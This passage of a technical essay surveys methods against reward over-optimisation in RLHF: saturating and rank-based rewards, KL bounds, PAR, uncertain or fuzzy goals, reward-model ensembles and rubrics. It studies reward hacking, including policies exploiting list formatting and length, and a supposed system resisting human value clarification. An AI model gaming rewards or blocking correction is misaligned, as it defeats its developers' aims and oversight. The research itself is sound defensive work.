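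probability under best-of-n = n × reference probability × rank^(n − 1),

where a response's rank is the share of the reference policy's responses that it beats. With n = 10, a response that beats 90% of the others becomes 3.9 times as likely, and one that beats half of them becomes 51 times less likely. The size of the reward does not appear in the formula. A developer who relies on best-of-n therefore can't reduce over-optimisation by squashing the reward model's scores into a narrow range.

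Passing a reward through a sigmoid keeps the ranking of options the same, so it doesn't change what a maximiser chooses if it faces no penalty and knows what each choice will lead to. In Neth's example, a sigmoid left the proxy's maximum in the same place. A softer reward changes behaviour only if something other than the ranking matters, such as a penalty or uncertainty about outcomes.

A graded reward can have a plateau. The membership function is flat up to 80 words, so cutting a text below 80 words earns no more reward. Maximising it therefore doesn't favour writing nothing at all, as maximising shortness would. Texts of 40 and 80 words score the same, so, as with a cut-off, any other term in the reward determines which is chosen.

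A saturating reward can also change which plan an optimiser chooses when outcomes are uncertain, because the optimiser has to average the reward over the possible outcomes. Suppose one plan for a summary is certain to get a raw score of 2, and another gets 0 or 5 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher average raw score, 2.5. After a sigmoid is applied, the safe plan gets 0.88 and the gamble averages only 0.75.

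Trade-offs between prompts work similarly, because one model summarises every post. Suppose one change to its weights would raise the score on a post from −1 to 0, and another would raise the score on a different post from 3 to 4.5. The second change increases the raw reward more. After a sigmoid, the first increases the reward by 0.23 and the second by 0.04, so training favours improving the poor summary.

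### A limit that holds however bad the proxy is

The remaining way the shape of a reward can matter is through a KL penalty, where a bounded reward provides a guarantee. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and B. The optimal policy under this penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward ÷ λ) ÷ C, where C is the average of exp(reward ÷ λ) over the reference policy's responses.

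1. No reward is above B, so exp(reward ÷ λ) is at most exp(B ÷ λ).
2. No reward is below 0, so every number in the average is at least 1, and therefore C is at least 1.
3. No response can therefore become more than exp(B ÷ λ) times as likely as under the reference policy.

With B = 1 and λ = 0.5, the limit is e², or about 7.4. If one in 10,000 of the reference policy's summaries reveals a private telephone number, then at most 7.4 in 10,000 of the new policy's summaries will do so. A quantiliser that samples from the top 13.5% has the same limit, and both limits hold even if the reward is inaccurate.

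The guarantee covers only the exactly optimal policy. A partly optimised policy has a weaker guarantee, provided its average reward minus the penalty is at least as high as the reference policy's. The penalty then can't exceed the gain in average reward, which is at most B, so the policy's KL divergence is at most B ÷ λ, or 2 nats in the example. Individual responses may still have become much more than 7.4 times as likely.

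The limit depends only on the ratio of B to λ. A developer who shrinks a reward's range from 10 to 1 without changing λ has in effect raised λ tenfold, and that weaker optimisation could by itself reduce over-optimisation. As with smoothed labels, a fair test of a new reward shape has to compare policies at the same divergence or tune λ separately for each reward.

The limit is also loose, and it grows very fast. At λ = 0.1 it is about 22,000. A reward can do much better if few responses earn the top score. Balashankar and colleagues use rank itself as a reward, estimating it for each prompt from 100 of the reference policy's responses. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which fixes C and makes the largest possible multiplier

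(1 ÷ λ) ÷ (1 − exp(−1 ÷ λ)).

This is 2.3 for λ = 0.5 and 10 for λ = 0.1. It holds for every prompt and every reward model, as long as there are no ties.

They trained policies on this reward with values of λ between 0.01 and 0.09 and judged the results with a larger reward model. On two conversation datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, the new reward gave higher win rates at a given KL divergence than the raw reward or three competing methods. On Reddit summaries it did about as well as the best of them. The larger model matched people's preferences only about 77% of the time, so small differences between methods may not reflect what people would prefer.

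### The log-sigmoid reward

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives a saturating reward from a definition of success. The paper defines a response as good if people would prefer it to some reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a response is good is σ(r − r_ref), where r is its reward and r_ref is the reference response's reward.

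They then ask for a policy that favours responses in proportion to their chance of being good:

new probability ∝ reference probability × P(good)^(1/λ).

The KL-penalised optimum has the same form, with exp(reward ÷ λ) in place of P(good)^(1/λ). The two agree if

reward = log P(good) = log σ(r − r_ref).

This reward rises almost one for one with r well below the reference response and flattens towards zero above it. For example, one response might beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With λ = 1, the raw reward multiplies the odds of the better one by 10, even though people would hardly notice the difference and the reward model probably can't detect it reliably. The log-sigmoid reward multiplies them by 1.01.

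With λ = 1, the policy is the reference policy conditioned on the response being good. If 20% of the reference policy's responses are good, no response can become more than five times as likely as it was under the reference policy. This conditioning is a graded version of picking at random from the responses that pass a threshold.

Subtracting r_ref is essential because the reward's zero point can differ from prompt to prompt, so a curve that flattens at a fixed score would flatten too early on some prompts and too late on others. When Wang and colleagues applied the log-sigmoid without subtracting r_ref, the policy did worse than with the raw reward. Subtracting r_ref without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts, because adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change the optimum.

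For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference response. For helpfulness, no stock reply would work as a reference, so they instead used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the reference policy's rewards on each prompt.

They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with many values of λ, using reward models with 220 million parameters as proxies and two larger models as judges. At every level of KL divergence, the log-sigmoid reward led to more wins than the raw one. When the two policies had the same KL divergence, the one trained on log-sigmoid rewards wrote fewer responses with very low or very high scores. It also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional, two tricks that the reward models scored too highly.

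This comparison answers the objection about weaker optimisation, because the advantage remained when Wang and colleagues used a smaller λ to reach the same divergence. They needed the smaller λ because a reward stops driving changes to the model once it saturates. However, they trained one of their two judges on the same human preferences as the proxies, which weakens the evidence because that judge may have missed errors it shared with them.

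### Preference as reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose two principles for transforming a reward. It should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then gradually level off. Their method, Preference as Reward or PAR, pays the policy

σ(r − r_ref),

averaged over one or more responses that the reference policy wrote to the same prompt. This is the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the new response. It starts near 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest, and reaches 0.95 when the gap in raw reward is 3. At a gap of 5 the slope is only about a fortieth of what it was at the start.

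The first principle comes from how PPO works. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward is still to come. Very large rewards are hard to predict because they vary a lot, and large errors in the critic's predictions cause large, erratic changes to the policy. Fu and colleagues prove that if each step's reward is smaller than 1 in size, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1 ÷ (1 − γ)², where γ is the factor by which PPO discounts later rewards. They used γ = 0.999, which makes the bound a million, so the smoother training curves they report are better evidence for the principle than the theorem is.

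The second principle is based on the finding that high reward-model scores are less reliable. In the experiments, the preference probability predicted by the reward model tracked an outside judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, and less closely above that.

The tests of both principles used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and about 33,000 prompts. DeepSeek-V3 judged each policy's responses against those of the starting model. Raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy score and raised the win rate, and so did capping the reward.

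For the second principle, they compared several S-shaped curves, including steeper sigmoids, a hyperbolic tangent and a polynomial approximation. Versions that subtracted the reference reward consistently did better than those that didn't. Using ten reference responses instead of one brought little improvement.

The most informative failure was a curve they call "Slow-Grow-Fast-Converge",

σ(3 × (r − r_ref − 3)).

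This reward curve is bounded between 0 and 1, like PAR, but it is almost flat at the start and climbs steeply around a gap of 3. Early win rates were low, and the policy over-optimised the reward later in training. The position of the slope may explain this. A predicted preference of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of about 1.4, where the reward is less than 0.01. To get nearly all of the reward, the policy had to reach scores beyond the range where the reward model was reliable. A bound on the reward doesn't help much if the policy can approach it only by exploiting the reward model's errors.

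The table gives results for different treatments of the reward after one pass through the training prompts. AlpacaEval reports a length-adjusted win rate against the starting model. MT-Bench scores conversations out of ten.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
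| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled from running minimum and maximum to 0–1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Fu and colleagues also tried three changes to the reward model itself. Averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win rate of 60.7%, and the other two gave 0.0%.

Clipping bounds the reward, but the bounds move with the running mean. As the policy's raw scores rise, the upper bound probably rises too, so the reward never levels off. The policy trained on clipped rewards wrote responses more than three times as long as the starting model's.

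Rescaling the reward to between 0 and 1 did nearly as well as PAR, although the rescaling is linear and never levels off. It does shrink the reward, and if raw scores spanned 20 points, this would have had the same effect as raising the penalty from the 0.005 used here to 0.1. Much of the improvement in the table might therefore come from weaker optimisation. PAR's shape seems to have mattered later, because its win rate held up in a second pass through the prompts while that of the rescaled reward fell.

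The exp(B ÷ λ) limit can't explain PAR's success, because with B = 1 and λ = 0.005 it allows a response to become e^200 times as likely. Training to the exact optimum would still push the policy towards the last few hundredths of reward. The protection must come from how training proceeds, probably because the slope becomes so shallow that the policy takes a long time to reach the optimum. Fu and colleagues conclude that PAR delays reward hacking and widens the period in which a developer can stop, but acknowledge that it has a limited effect on the best version of the policy. A developer who could stop ordinary training at the right moment would do about as well, but with PAR the reward curve flattens at about the time when it is safe to stop.

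### Other models and later tests

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison between PAR and the raw reward with four base models, using Anthropic's dataset of conversations and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Two of the researchers also judged 200 comparisons by hand and put the policy's win rate at 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from GPT-5-nano's judgments.

When Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO on the raw reward, its win rate fell gradually while its proxy score kept rising, which is over-optimisation. Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1-8B went through a similar phase and then collapsed, with proxy score and win rate falling together. This collapse is a failure of training, because the optimiser is no longer raising even the proxy score. PAR prevented both problems in these three models. Qwen3-4B had neither problem, and PAR brought no clear benefit.

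PAR's gains were smaller with GRPO, an algorithm without a critic. On Llama 3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 under the raw reward. It also fell under PAR, to about 0.62, while DPO reached about 0.74. On Qwen3-4B, the raw reward finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues take the smaller gains as support for their view that PAR works largely by stabilising the critic.

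GRPO can undo the levelling-off of a saturating reward such as PAR. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, rewards of 0.990 and 0.995 therefore have the same effect on training as rewards of 0.2 and 0.8.

*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used PAR as one of the baselines for its own method, training two Qwen3 models with GRPO. On Anthropic's conversations, PAR raised the average score from 0.835 to 0.849 for the smaller model and from 0.867 to 0.876 for the larger. On mathematics problems, accuracy went from 39.8% to 39.3% for the smaller model and from 54.8% to 55.0% for the larger. The mathematics result was predictable because each answer is either right or wrong, so the reward has only two values, and after any increasing transformation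 GRPO's normalisation turns them into the same two values as before. The differences of up to half a point are presumably due to chance variation between runs.

Zhou and colleagues also corrupted 5% or 10% of the rewards in the conversations, giving poor responses the highest reward in their group and good ones the lowest. Measured by the proxy, training with PAR scored slightly lower than training with the raw reward at 5% corruption and slightly higher at 10%. A bounded reward limits the size of errors, but these errors were already within the normal range of scores.

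Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid reward beat the raw reward at every level of divergence, but in Fu's experiments it did not stop the win rate from falling as the proxy score rose. These results are compatible because Wang's team compared policies that had diverged equally, whereas Fu's team used the same small λ for every method. At that λ, the log-sigmoid is much stronger relative to the penalty than PAR is, since its slope is 0.5 at the reference reward and approaches 1 below it, while PAR's never exceeds 0.25. Fu's result shows that the log-sigmoid still needs an adequate penalty. A fuller test would tune λ for each method.

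### Where the reward should level off

Flattening a reward too early can stop learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a policy's responses to each prompt earn nearly the same reward, its parameters stay close to their starting values for a long time. *SHIFT* (2026) reports that training stalled on video models when a sigmoid reward saturated near 0 or 1, leaving almost no difference between responses. The researchers went back to the raw score and limited the size of each update instead. Their sigmoid was not centred on a reference reward, and Fu and colleagues had also found this to be a disadvantage.

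Sometimes the reward should get steeper towards the top instead of levelling off. Balashankar and colleagues found that when developers plan to apply best-of-4 to the trained policy's responses, a reward of exp(10 × rank) works better than rank itself. It improved the win rate by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries over the best competing method. Best-of-4 keeps only the highest-scoring of four responses, so a policy that is occasionally excellent is worth more than one that is reliably good. But such a reward also gives the strongest incentive at the top, where scores are least reliable, and another reward model judged the responses in these experiments.

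Each addition to a reward also gives the policy something new to exploit, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns. For example, if a developer adds the membership function for length, the policy might leave out spaces so that the word counter treats several words as one.

Fu and colleagues leave open how quickly a reward should level off. The comparisons used to train a reward model can't be used to decide this, because they don't indicate when a summary is good enough. Wang's 85th percentile adjusts to each prompt, but it measures quality only relative to the reference policy. Suppose the reward depended only on length, and the lengths of the reference policy's summaries had a standard deviation of 20 words for each article. A "good" summary would then have at most 119 words for an article on which the policy averages 140, and at most 69 for one on which it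 averages 90, regardless of what the user would call reasonably short.

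## Treating the goal itself as fuzzy or uncertain

Thresholds, ramps and saturating curves all give the optimiser one fixed reward. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, proposed giving the optimiser a best guess at the goal and a description of how rough that guess is. The optimiser would then treat each instruction as an example of what people want rather than a complete statement of it.

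His example is a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses reward for every turn it takes. The shortest route runs over a baby, so the designers add a penalty for crushing babies. The robot then steers around the baby but crushes some vases, because there is no penalty for that. This is the "closest unblocked strategy" of the title. A system barred from one bad plan switches to the most similar plan that is still allowed.

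The designers could label a few objects and let the robot generalise, rather than assign a value to every object. In Armstrong's example, people value about one in six kinds of object, each a tenth as much as a baby. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per turn and 100 points for crushing a baby. The expected penalty for crushing an unfamiliar object is then 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 points, so the robot will crush one only if that saves at least two turns.

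People also tend to underestimate how much they will mind the damage. Armstrong imagines designers who first say that one object in twelve matters, then raise this to one in nine and one in six as they learn from the damage, although in hindsight they value one in three. A robot that detected the pattern in these corrections could go straight to one in three. The expected loss from crushing an object would then be 3.3, so crushing one would be worthwhile only if it saved at least four turns.

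The robot has become more careful because its goal now includes the information that unlabelled objects are often valuable, not because the goal is uncertain. A robot with a fixed penalty of 3.3 points for every unfamiliar object would take the same route. If an optimiser maximises an expected total and learns nothing more along the way, an uncertain goal is equivalent to a fixed goal that is the average of the candidates.

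### When no fact would settle the question

In a later post, *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata*, Armstrong separates uncertainty, which more knowledge can resolve, from fuzziness, which it cannot. He imagines simulating a hundred reasonable ways of introducing someone to population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, when they have never thought about it before. In 45 they come to favour the greatest total well-being, in 15 the greatest average well-being, and in 40 a compromise. We would then know everything about what they would think, but we would still have to decide what to count as their opinion.

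Armstrong lists several ways of deciding. We could round the result to the most common answer. We could put the three theories on a common scale and add them up, with weights of 45, 15 and 40 or with equal weights. Or we could keep the original weights but use a smooth minimum, which gives most influence to whichever theory rates an outcome lowest. One common formula is

smooth minimum = −(1/k) log(sum of weight × exp(−k × score)).

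With a small k this is close to the weighted average, and with a large k it approaches the lowest score.

Suppose policy A scores 1.0 on total well-being, 0 on average well-being and 0.3 on the compromise. Policy B scores 0.8, 0 and 0.9, and policy C scores 0.6 on all three. With k = 5, the rules give these results:

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round to total well-being | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
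| Average with weights 45-15-40 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.60 | B |
| Average with equal weights | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.60 | C |
| Smooth minimum with weights 45-15-40 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.60 | C |

Rounding and the original weights both lead to a policy with the lowest possible score on average well-being. Armstrong regards all of these rules as valid, because nobody has defined how to resolve such a case.

People usually start with examples of good and bad behaviour rather than weights on finished theories, and somebody has to decide how to extend those examples. Armstrong compares this to training a classifier to recognise dogs. If a friend held up a sign in a photograph, begging us to label the photograph "dog" so that his captors would let him go, we might well do so even though he isn't a dog. A good classifier therefore sometimes has to give a different answer from its labellers, and more labels of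 the same kind won't teach it when to do so.

### What the weights mean

Whether it makes sense to average the 45, 15 and 40 depends partly on what vagueness is. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) describe three philosophical accounts of vagueness and connect each with a style of design.

Epistemicists believe that "reasonably short" has a sharp but hidden boundary. If they are right, the weights are probabilities, and more information could help us locate the boundary. The natural design is then a system that keeps observing people's choices and learns their preferences.

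Others hold that the language is unsettled. On this view, a word's meaning is settled only to the extent that its speakers agree on it, and two communities can use the same word differently without disagreeing about the world. Developers who think this way adopt definitions for particular purposes, such as a mathematical measure of fairness or an industry standard. The weights then describe how people use the word, and the rule for combining them is a convention.

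A third group holds that no definition is objectively better than its rivals and that no single scheme can fit all human values. If brevity and completeness can't be measured on a common scale, for example, no way of weighting them is correct. Dobbe and colleagues associate this view with refusal, in which the people affected reject a specification outright.

Preference learning works badly where behaviour is hard to observe or where observing it would amount to surveillance. Setting standards can leave the decision to developers, and refusal does not by itself produce a better system. Dobbe and colleagues therefore want developers to deliberate with the people affected and to keep channels open for dissent. Their pairing of each design with a view of vagueness is not strict, because someone who thinks that "short" has no hidden boundary can still learn from users' choices, which are evidence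 of how the community uses the word.

### Does uncertainty restrain an optimiser?

Armstrong himself found a case in which uncertainty makes no difference. In *All I know is Goodhart*, he considers an agent that knows its proxy differs from the true goal by some unknown correction. If every possible correction is as likely as its opposite, the corrections cancel, and each policy's expected true value equals its proxy score. The agent then maximises the proxy, just as it would if it were certain that the proxy was the true goal.

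Suppose an assistant is rewarded for the number of facts in a summary, and its usual style scores 0, a dense style 5 and a crammed style 10. This reward is a proxy for the summary's true value, and two corrections to it are equally likely. One subtracts 1 from the dense style and 14 from the crammed style, and the other adds the same amounts. The averages are still 5 and 10, so the assistant chooses the crammed style. Now suppose it knows that maximising the proxy gives a worse result than its usual style. Only the negative correction fits this, so the dense style is worth 4 and the crammed style −4, and the assistant chooses the dense style.

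Armstrong thinks people who worry about Goodhart's law usually know something about which way the reward is wrong. If a nail factory earns reward for straight pieces of metal, we fear that it will make metal rods instead of nails. If the reward were wrong in the opposite direction, the true goal would be twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody wants.

A commenter objected that the agent could look for a different policy that scores almost as high. An assistant that knows only that cramming is bad might leave out every verb and score 9.9. Armstrong conceded that a single bit of information can't help much.

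His post *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) describes a robot that earns reward either for time spent in the left square or for time spent in the right one, and never learns which. If it assigns a 51% probability to the left square, it maximises expected reward by staying there for ever, even though this looks fanatical. If reward instead grew with the square root of the time spent in the correct square, the best plan for 100 turns would be 52 on the left and 48 on the right.

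Armstrong concludes that we find extreme plans alarming because we know things about our goals that the specification omits. We know that returns diminish. We also expect the true goal to be more complicated than our proxies, so a system that favours simple hypotheses will give the true goal too little weight.

Abram Demski answered Armstrong's proposal in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. If each candidate goal is slightly wrong, a weighted mixture of them is also slightly wrong, so he sees no reason to think it is safe to optimise without limit. The incentive to hedge is also weak. Suppose the true goal has a weight of 0.4, other candidates share the remaining 0.6, and all scores run from 0 to 1. An outcome that scores 0 on the true goal and 1 on the others averages 0.6, which beats an outcome that scores 0.55 on every goal. Without further assumptions, only a weight above ½ guarantees that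 the true goal has any influence on the choice.

Armstrong replied that this assumes goals roughly linear in resources. He considered instead the case where every candidate has diminishing returns and its score falls steeply if some key feature disappears. If all candidates already score 0.9, sacrificing the true goal gains at most 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and loses 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Demski agreed that extra assumptions could help, but preferred to rely on the overlap between candidates. They all generalise from the same data, so it should be hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing one. He suspected this would not be quite enough.

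Armstrong and Demski also disagreed about whether the candidates would include the true goal, as Bayesian guarantees usually require. Armstrong would define the goal as whatever a specified process produces, and make the set of candidates so large that it is certain to include the result. Demski doubts that people have an exact utility function to include. He also withdrew his earlier claim that Bayes' rule beats the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The rule gives the right discount only if the system's starting probabilities are right. A system can correct its estimates against experience, but it has little experience of extreme values.

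Wei Dai, another commenter, asked what would be lost if the fuzziness were never resolved, since a powerful system might use enormous resources on things that people could have valued but don't. Armstrong accepts this as a known loss that avoids a likely disaster, and expects it to be modest if extra resources matter less and less to people. But Wei Dai pointed out that the system would have a reason to stop people from clarifying their values, since the clarified values would no longer match its goal. Preventing this would require a system that accepts correction or shutdown, and most of the safety would then come from that willingness. Armstrong acknowledged that his proposal was not a design for such a system.

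Uncertainty by itself therefore does little to restrain an optimiser. Restraint comes from information about the direction in which the proxy errs, or from candidate goals whose values fall steeply when something important disappears. In both cases, the candidates must include something close to the true goal. If that candidate has a low weight, a smooth minimum over the candidates can still protect it where an average would not.

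### Leaving some comparisons open

Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. His reason is that some strong moral intuitions contradict one another. Adding people whose lives are worth living to a very happy population, while harming nobody, seems to make things no worse. Sharing well-being equally and slightly raising the average then seems an improvement. Repeating these steps eventually produces a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, which seems worse than the original population. These judgements form a cycle, so no ranking can respect them all.

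Learning the objective from people doesn't remove the problem, because their pairwise choices contain the same cycle, and a network that outputs a single number has to break the cycle somewhere. Eckersley suggests leaving some comparisons open instead, and proves that at least two must be left open. If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C, so the comparison between A and C can't be open while the other two are settled.

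The system could also attach probabilities to rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one judgement in the cycle, so the probabilities of violating each judgement add up to at least 1. In a cycle of four judgements, some judgement therefore has at least a 25% chance of being violated. For n + 1 judgements, the bound is 1 ÷ (n + 1).

A system that leaves some comparisons between options unresolved still has to act. One of Eckersley's suggestions is to take the action most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise to ask a person. For example, when a shorter and a longer summary are nearly tied, a summariser could ask the user which they prefer.

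He also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, while agents whose objectives are uncertain will not, unless others threaten a wide range of goals. He offers no proof of either. The second conjecture can't hold for every decision rule, because an agent that averages over its candidate goals acts on one definite objective. If more resources would serve every candidate goal, being unsure which is right gives the agent no reason to leave resources to others.

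### Judging an outcome by its worst score

A cautious rule is to score an outcome under every admissible precise reading of the goal and keep the lowest score. If that score is 0.6, the outcome gets at least 0.6 on every reading. The optimiser can't raise the lowest score by exploiting a fault in one reading, because the outcome must also score well on the others. The rule suits vague goals because it doesn't require a probability for each reading, and there may be no fact for such a probability to describe.

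Suppose the admissible limits for "reasonably short" are spread evenly from 80 to 150 words. Averaging over them scores a summary by the share of limits it meets, which reproduces the membership function in the discussion of graded rewards. The cautious rule gives full marks up to 80 words and none beyond, so it replaces the vague limit with a sharp threshold at the strictest reading.

The cautious rule makes more difference when readings of the goal conflict. An 80-word summary might score 1 under a reading that stresses brevity and 0.3 under one that stresses coverage, while a 120-word summary scores 0.6 under both. The shorter summary has the higher average, 0.65 to 0.60, but the cautious rule selects the longer one because its lowest score is 0.6 rather than 0.3.

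This caution has drawbacks. If we admit one eccentric reader who accepts nothing over 40 words, the limit halves, and it is itself vague which readings we should admit. The scores also have to share a scale. If one reading's scores run only from 0 to 0.5 and the others' run from 0 to 1, that reading will usually give the lowest score and so determine the result. And if readings conflict badly enough, every summary may score zero, in which case the scores can't guide training.

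Karwowski and colleagues derived a reinforcement learning method that maximises the worst-case reward when the true reward is uncertain. The most similar practical method for language models is to use an ensemble of reward models.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores, in the hope that different models make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

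Suppose five reward models give a rambling answer scores of 3.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and all give a sensible answer 0.8. The rambling answer has the higher average, 1.0 to 0.8, because one model badly overrates it. The sensible answer wins if answers are ranked by their lowest score, 0.8 to 0.4, or by their average minus half the variance, 0.8 to about 0.5.

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement between people.

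With best-of-n and 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles finished with about 30% more gold reward than single reward models when labels were clean, and up to about 75% more when they were noisy. These figures are for n = 12,500, where single models may already have been past their peak, in which case a developer who stopped earlier would have gained less from an ensemble. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance did not lead to over-optimisation, but taking the plain average did when labels were noisy.

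Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (λ = 0.01). A single reward model needed λ = 0.2, which greatly reduced the gold reward. Ensembles therefore seem to complement a KL penalty, and they helped at every proxy size and dataset size tested.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more cautious conclusion using human preferences instead of synthetic ones. They trained five base models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models with different base models scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

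On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the reference policy 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they shared a base model and to 90% when their base models differed. A larger reward model judged the summaries. It was trained on the same comparisons, so it could share the ensembles' errors, but a separate language model also rated the ensembles' choices above those of single reward models.

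Taking the lowest score was generally worse than the other rules, though cautious rules did slightly better than averaging with small reward models on the summaries. Taking the minimum also has a problem of scale, because comparisons don't fix a reward's zero point, so the lowest score may simply come from the model with the lowest zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected this by adding a term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero.

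Training and running several reward models takes a lot of computing resources. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this burden by giving one network three output layers, and reports gold rewards similar to those of three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of small trainable add-ons (LoRA adapters) resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles remain the usual way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty.

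The most pessimistic recent result is from Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), who conclude in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping a policy close to its reference at first makes it more exploitable later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of λ, then trained each version further on mathematics problems, using the average score of three reward models. Their measure of reward-hacking damage was 31 for the smallest λ, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the largest.

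This evidence is weak. Three values would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The measure subtracts accuracy from proxy reward after dividing each by its starting size, and in one run the difference reached −3 million, which suggests a starting accuracy close to zero. The experiment also didn't compare the ensemble with a single reward model, so it doesn't show whether the ensemble helped.

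### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues provide stronger evidence of shared errors. They found several patterns that policies acquired during reinforcement learning and that ensembles failed to prevent. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they shared with the original post. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vaguer summary has fewer facts to get wrong.

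In each case, every member of the ensemble rewarded the habit. The human comparisons slightly favoured summaries that were longer and contained more copied text, and all the reward models extended that pattern far beyond the data, so their agreement was no sign that they were right. Disagreement between members tends to be informative near the training data, but a policy can move to responses where all of them are wrong in the same direction. Taking the lowest score doesn't help there, because even the lowest score is too high. Demski hoped that the overlap between candidates would protect the true goal, but it can also protect a mistake they share.

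Reward models that differ only in their random seeds do not represent different readings of a vague goal. If all five learn from the same pooled labels, none of them represents the reader who wants at most 80 words or the one who would accept 150. A developer could get closer to the cautious rule by training a separate reward model on each group's labels and taking the lowest score. But if both groups of labellers overrate lists, both reward models will probably learn that bias.

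## Combining many criteria in rubrics

An ensemble of reward models can learn to overrate lists without any developer having decided to reward lists. A rubric makes such decisions explicit. The developer, or a language model working for them, splits a vague goal into written criteria and gives each a weight. A second language model, the judge, reads each response and decides which criteria it meets. A formula then turns the verdicts into a reward, usually

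score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria.

Each prompt normally has its own rubric. In a medical example from *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), naming the right diagnosis and recognising an emergency have high weights, while mentioning the usual treatment has a low one. Some criteria describe things to avoid, and a response earns credit for avoiding them.

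### Which response wins

Suppose a rubric for summaries gives weight 4 to one critical criterion, that the summary states the article's main finding correctly. Six easy criteria, such as naming the author, giving the date and using complete sentences, have weight 1 each. Summary A meets all six easy criteria but gets the finding wrong, so it scores 6/10. Summary B gets the finding right but meets only one easy criterion, so it scores 5/10. If the developer gives zero to any summary that fails the critical criterion, A scores 0/10 and B still scores 5/10.

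Giving the critical criterion a weight above 5 would also put B ahead. But if someone adds ten more easy criteria that A meets and B doesn't, the weight has to be above 15.

The table adds summary C, which meets every criterion except an easy one. For the last row, the developer puts the critical criterion and two easy ones in one group, with a combined weight of 6, and the other four in a second group. A summary earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. C's one failure is in the second group.

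| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth minimum, k = 5 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Critical criterion must hold | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Two joint groups | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |

The minimum gives all three summaries the same score because each fails at least one criterion. *Refinements of the maximin approach to decision-making in a fuzzy environment* (1996) describes this rule as natural for fuzzy goals that can't compensate for one another, but notes that its ranking is very coarse. One of the paper's refinements, the lexicographical one, breaks ties between options with the same lowest score by comparing their next-lowest scores, and so on. With yes/no verdicts this amounts to counting failures, so A, with one failure, would again beat B, with five.

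The smooth minimum, which Armstrong suggested for combining moral theories, doesn't help here either. With yes/no verdicts, it depends only on the weighted share of criteria that a response meets, so it ranks responses exactly as the weighted sum does. B leaves both joint groups incomplete, so using the groups doesn't put B ahead of A. A developer who uses such groups still has to decide which criteria belong together.

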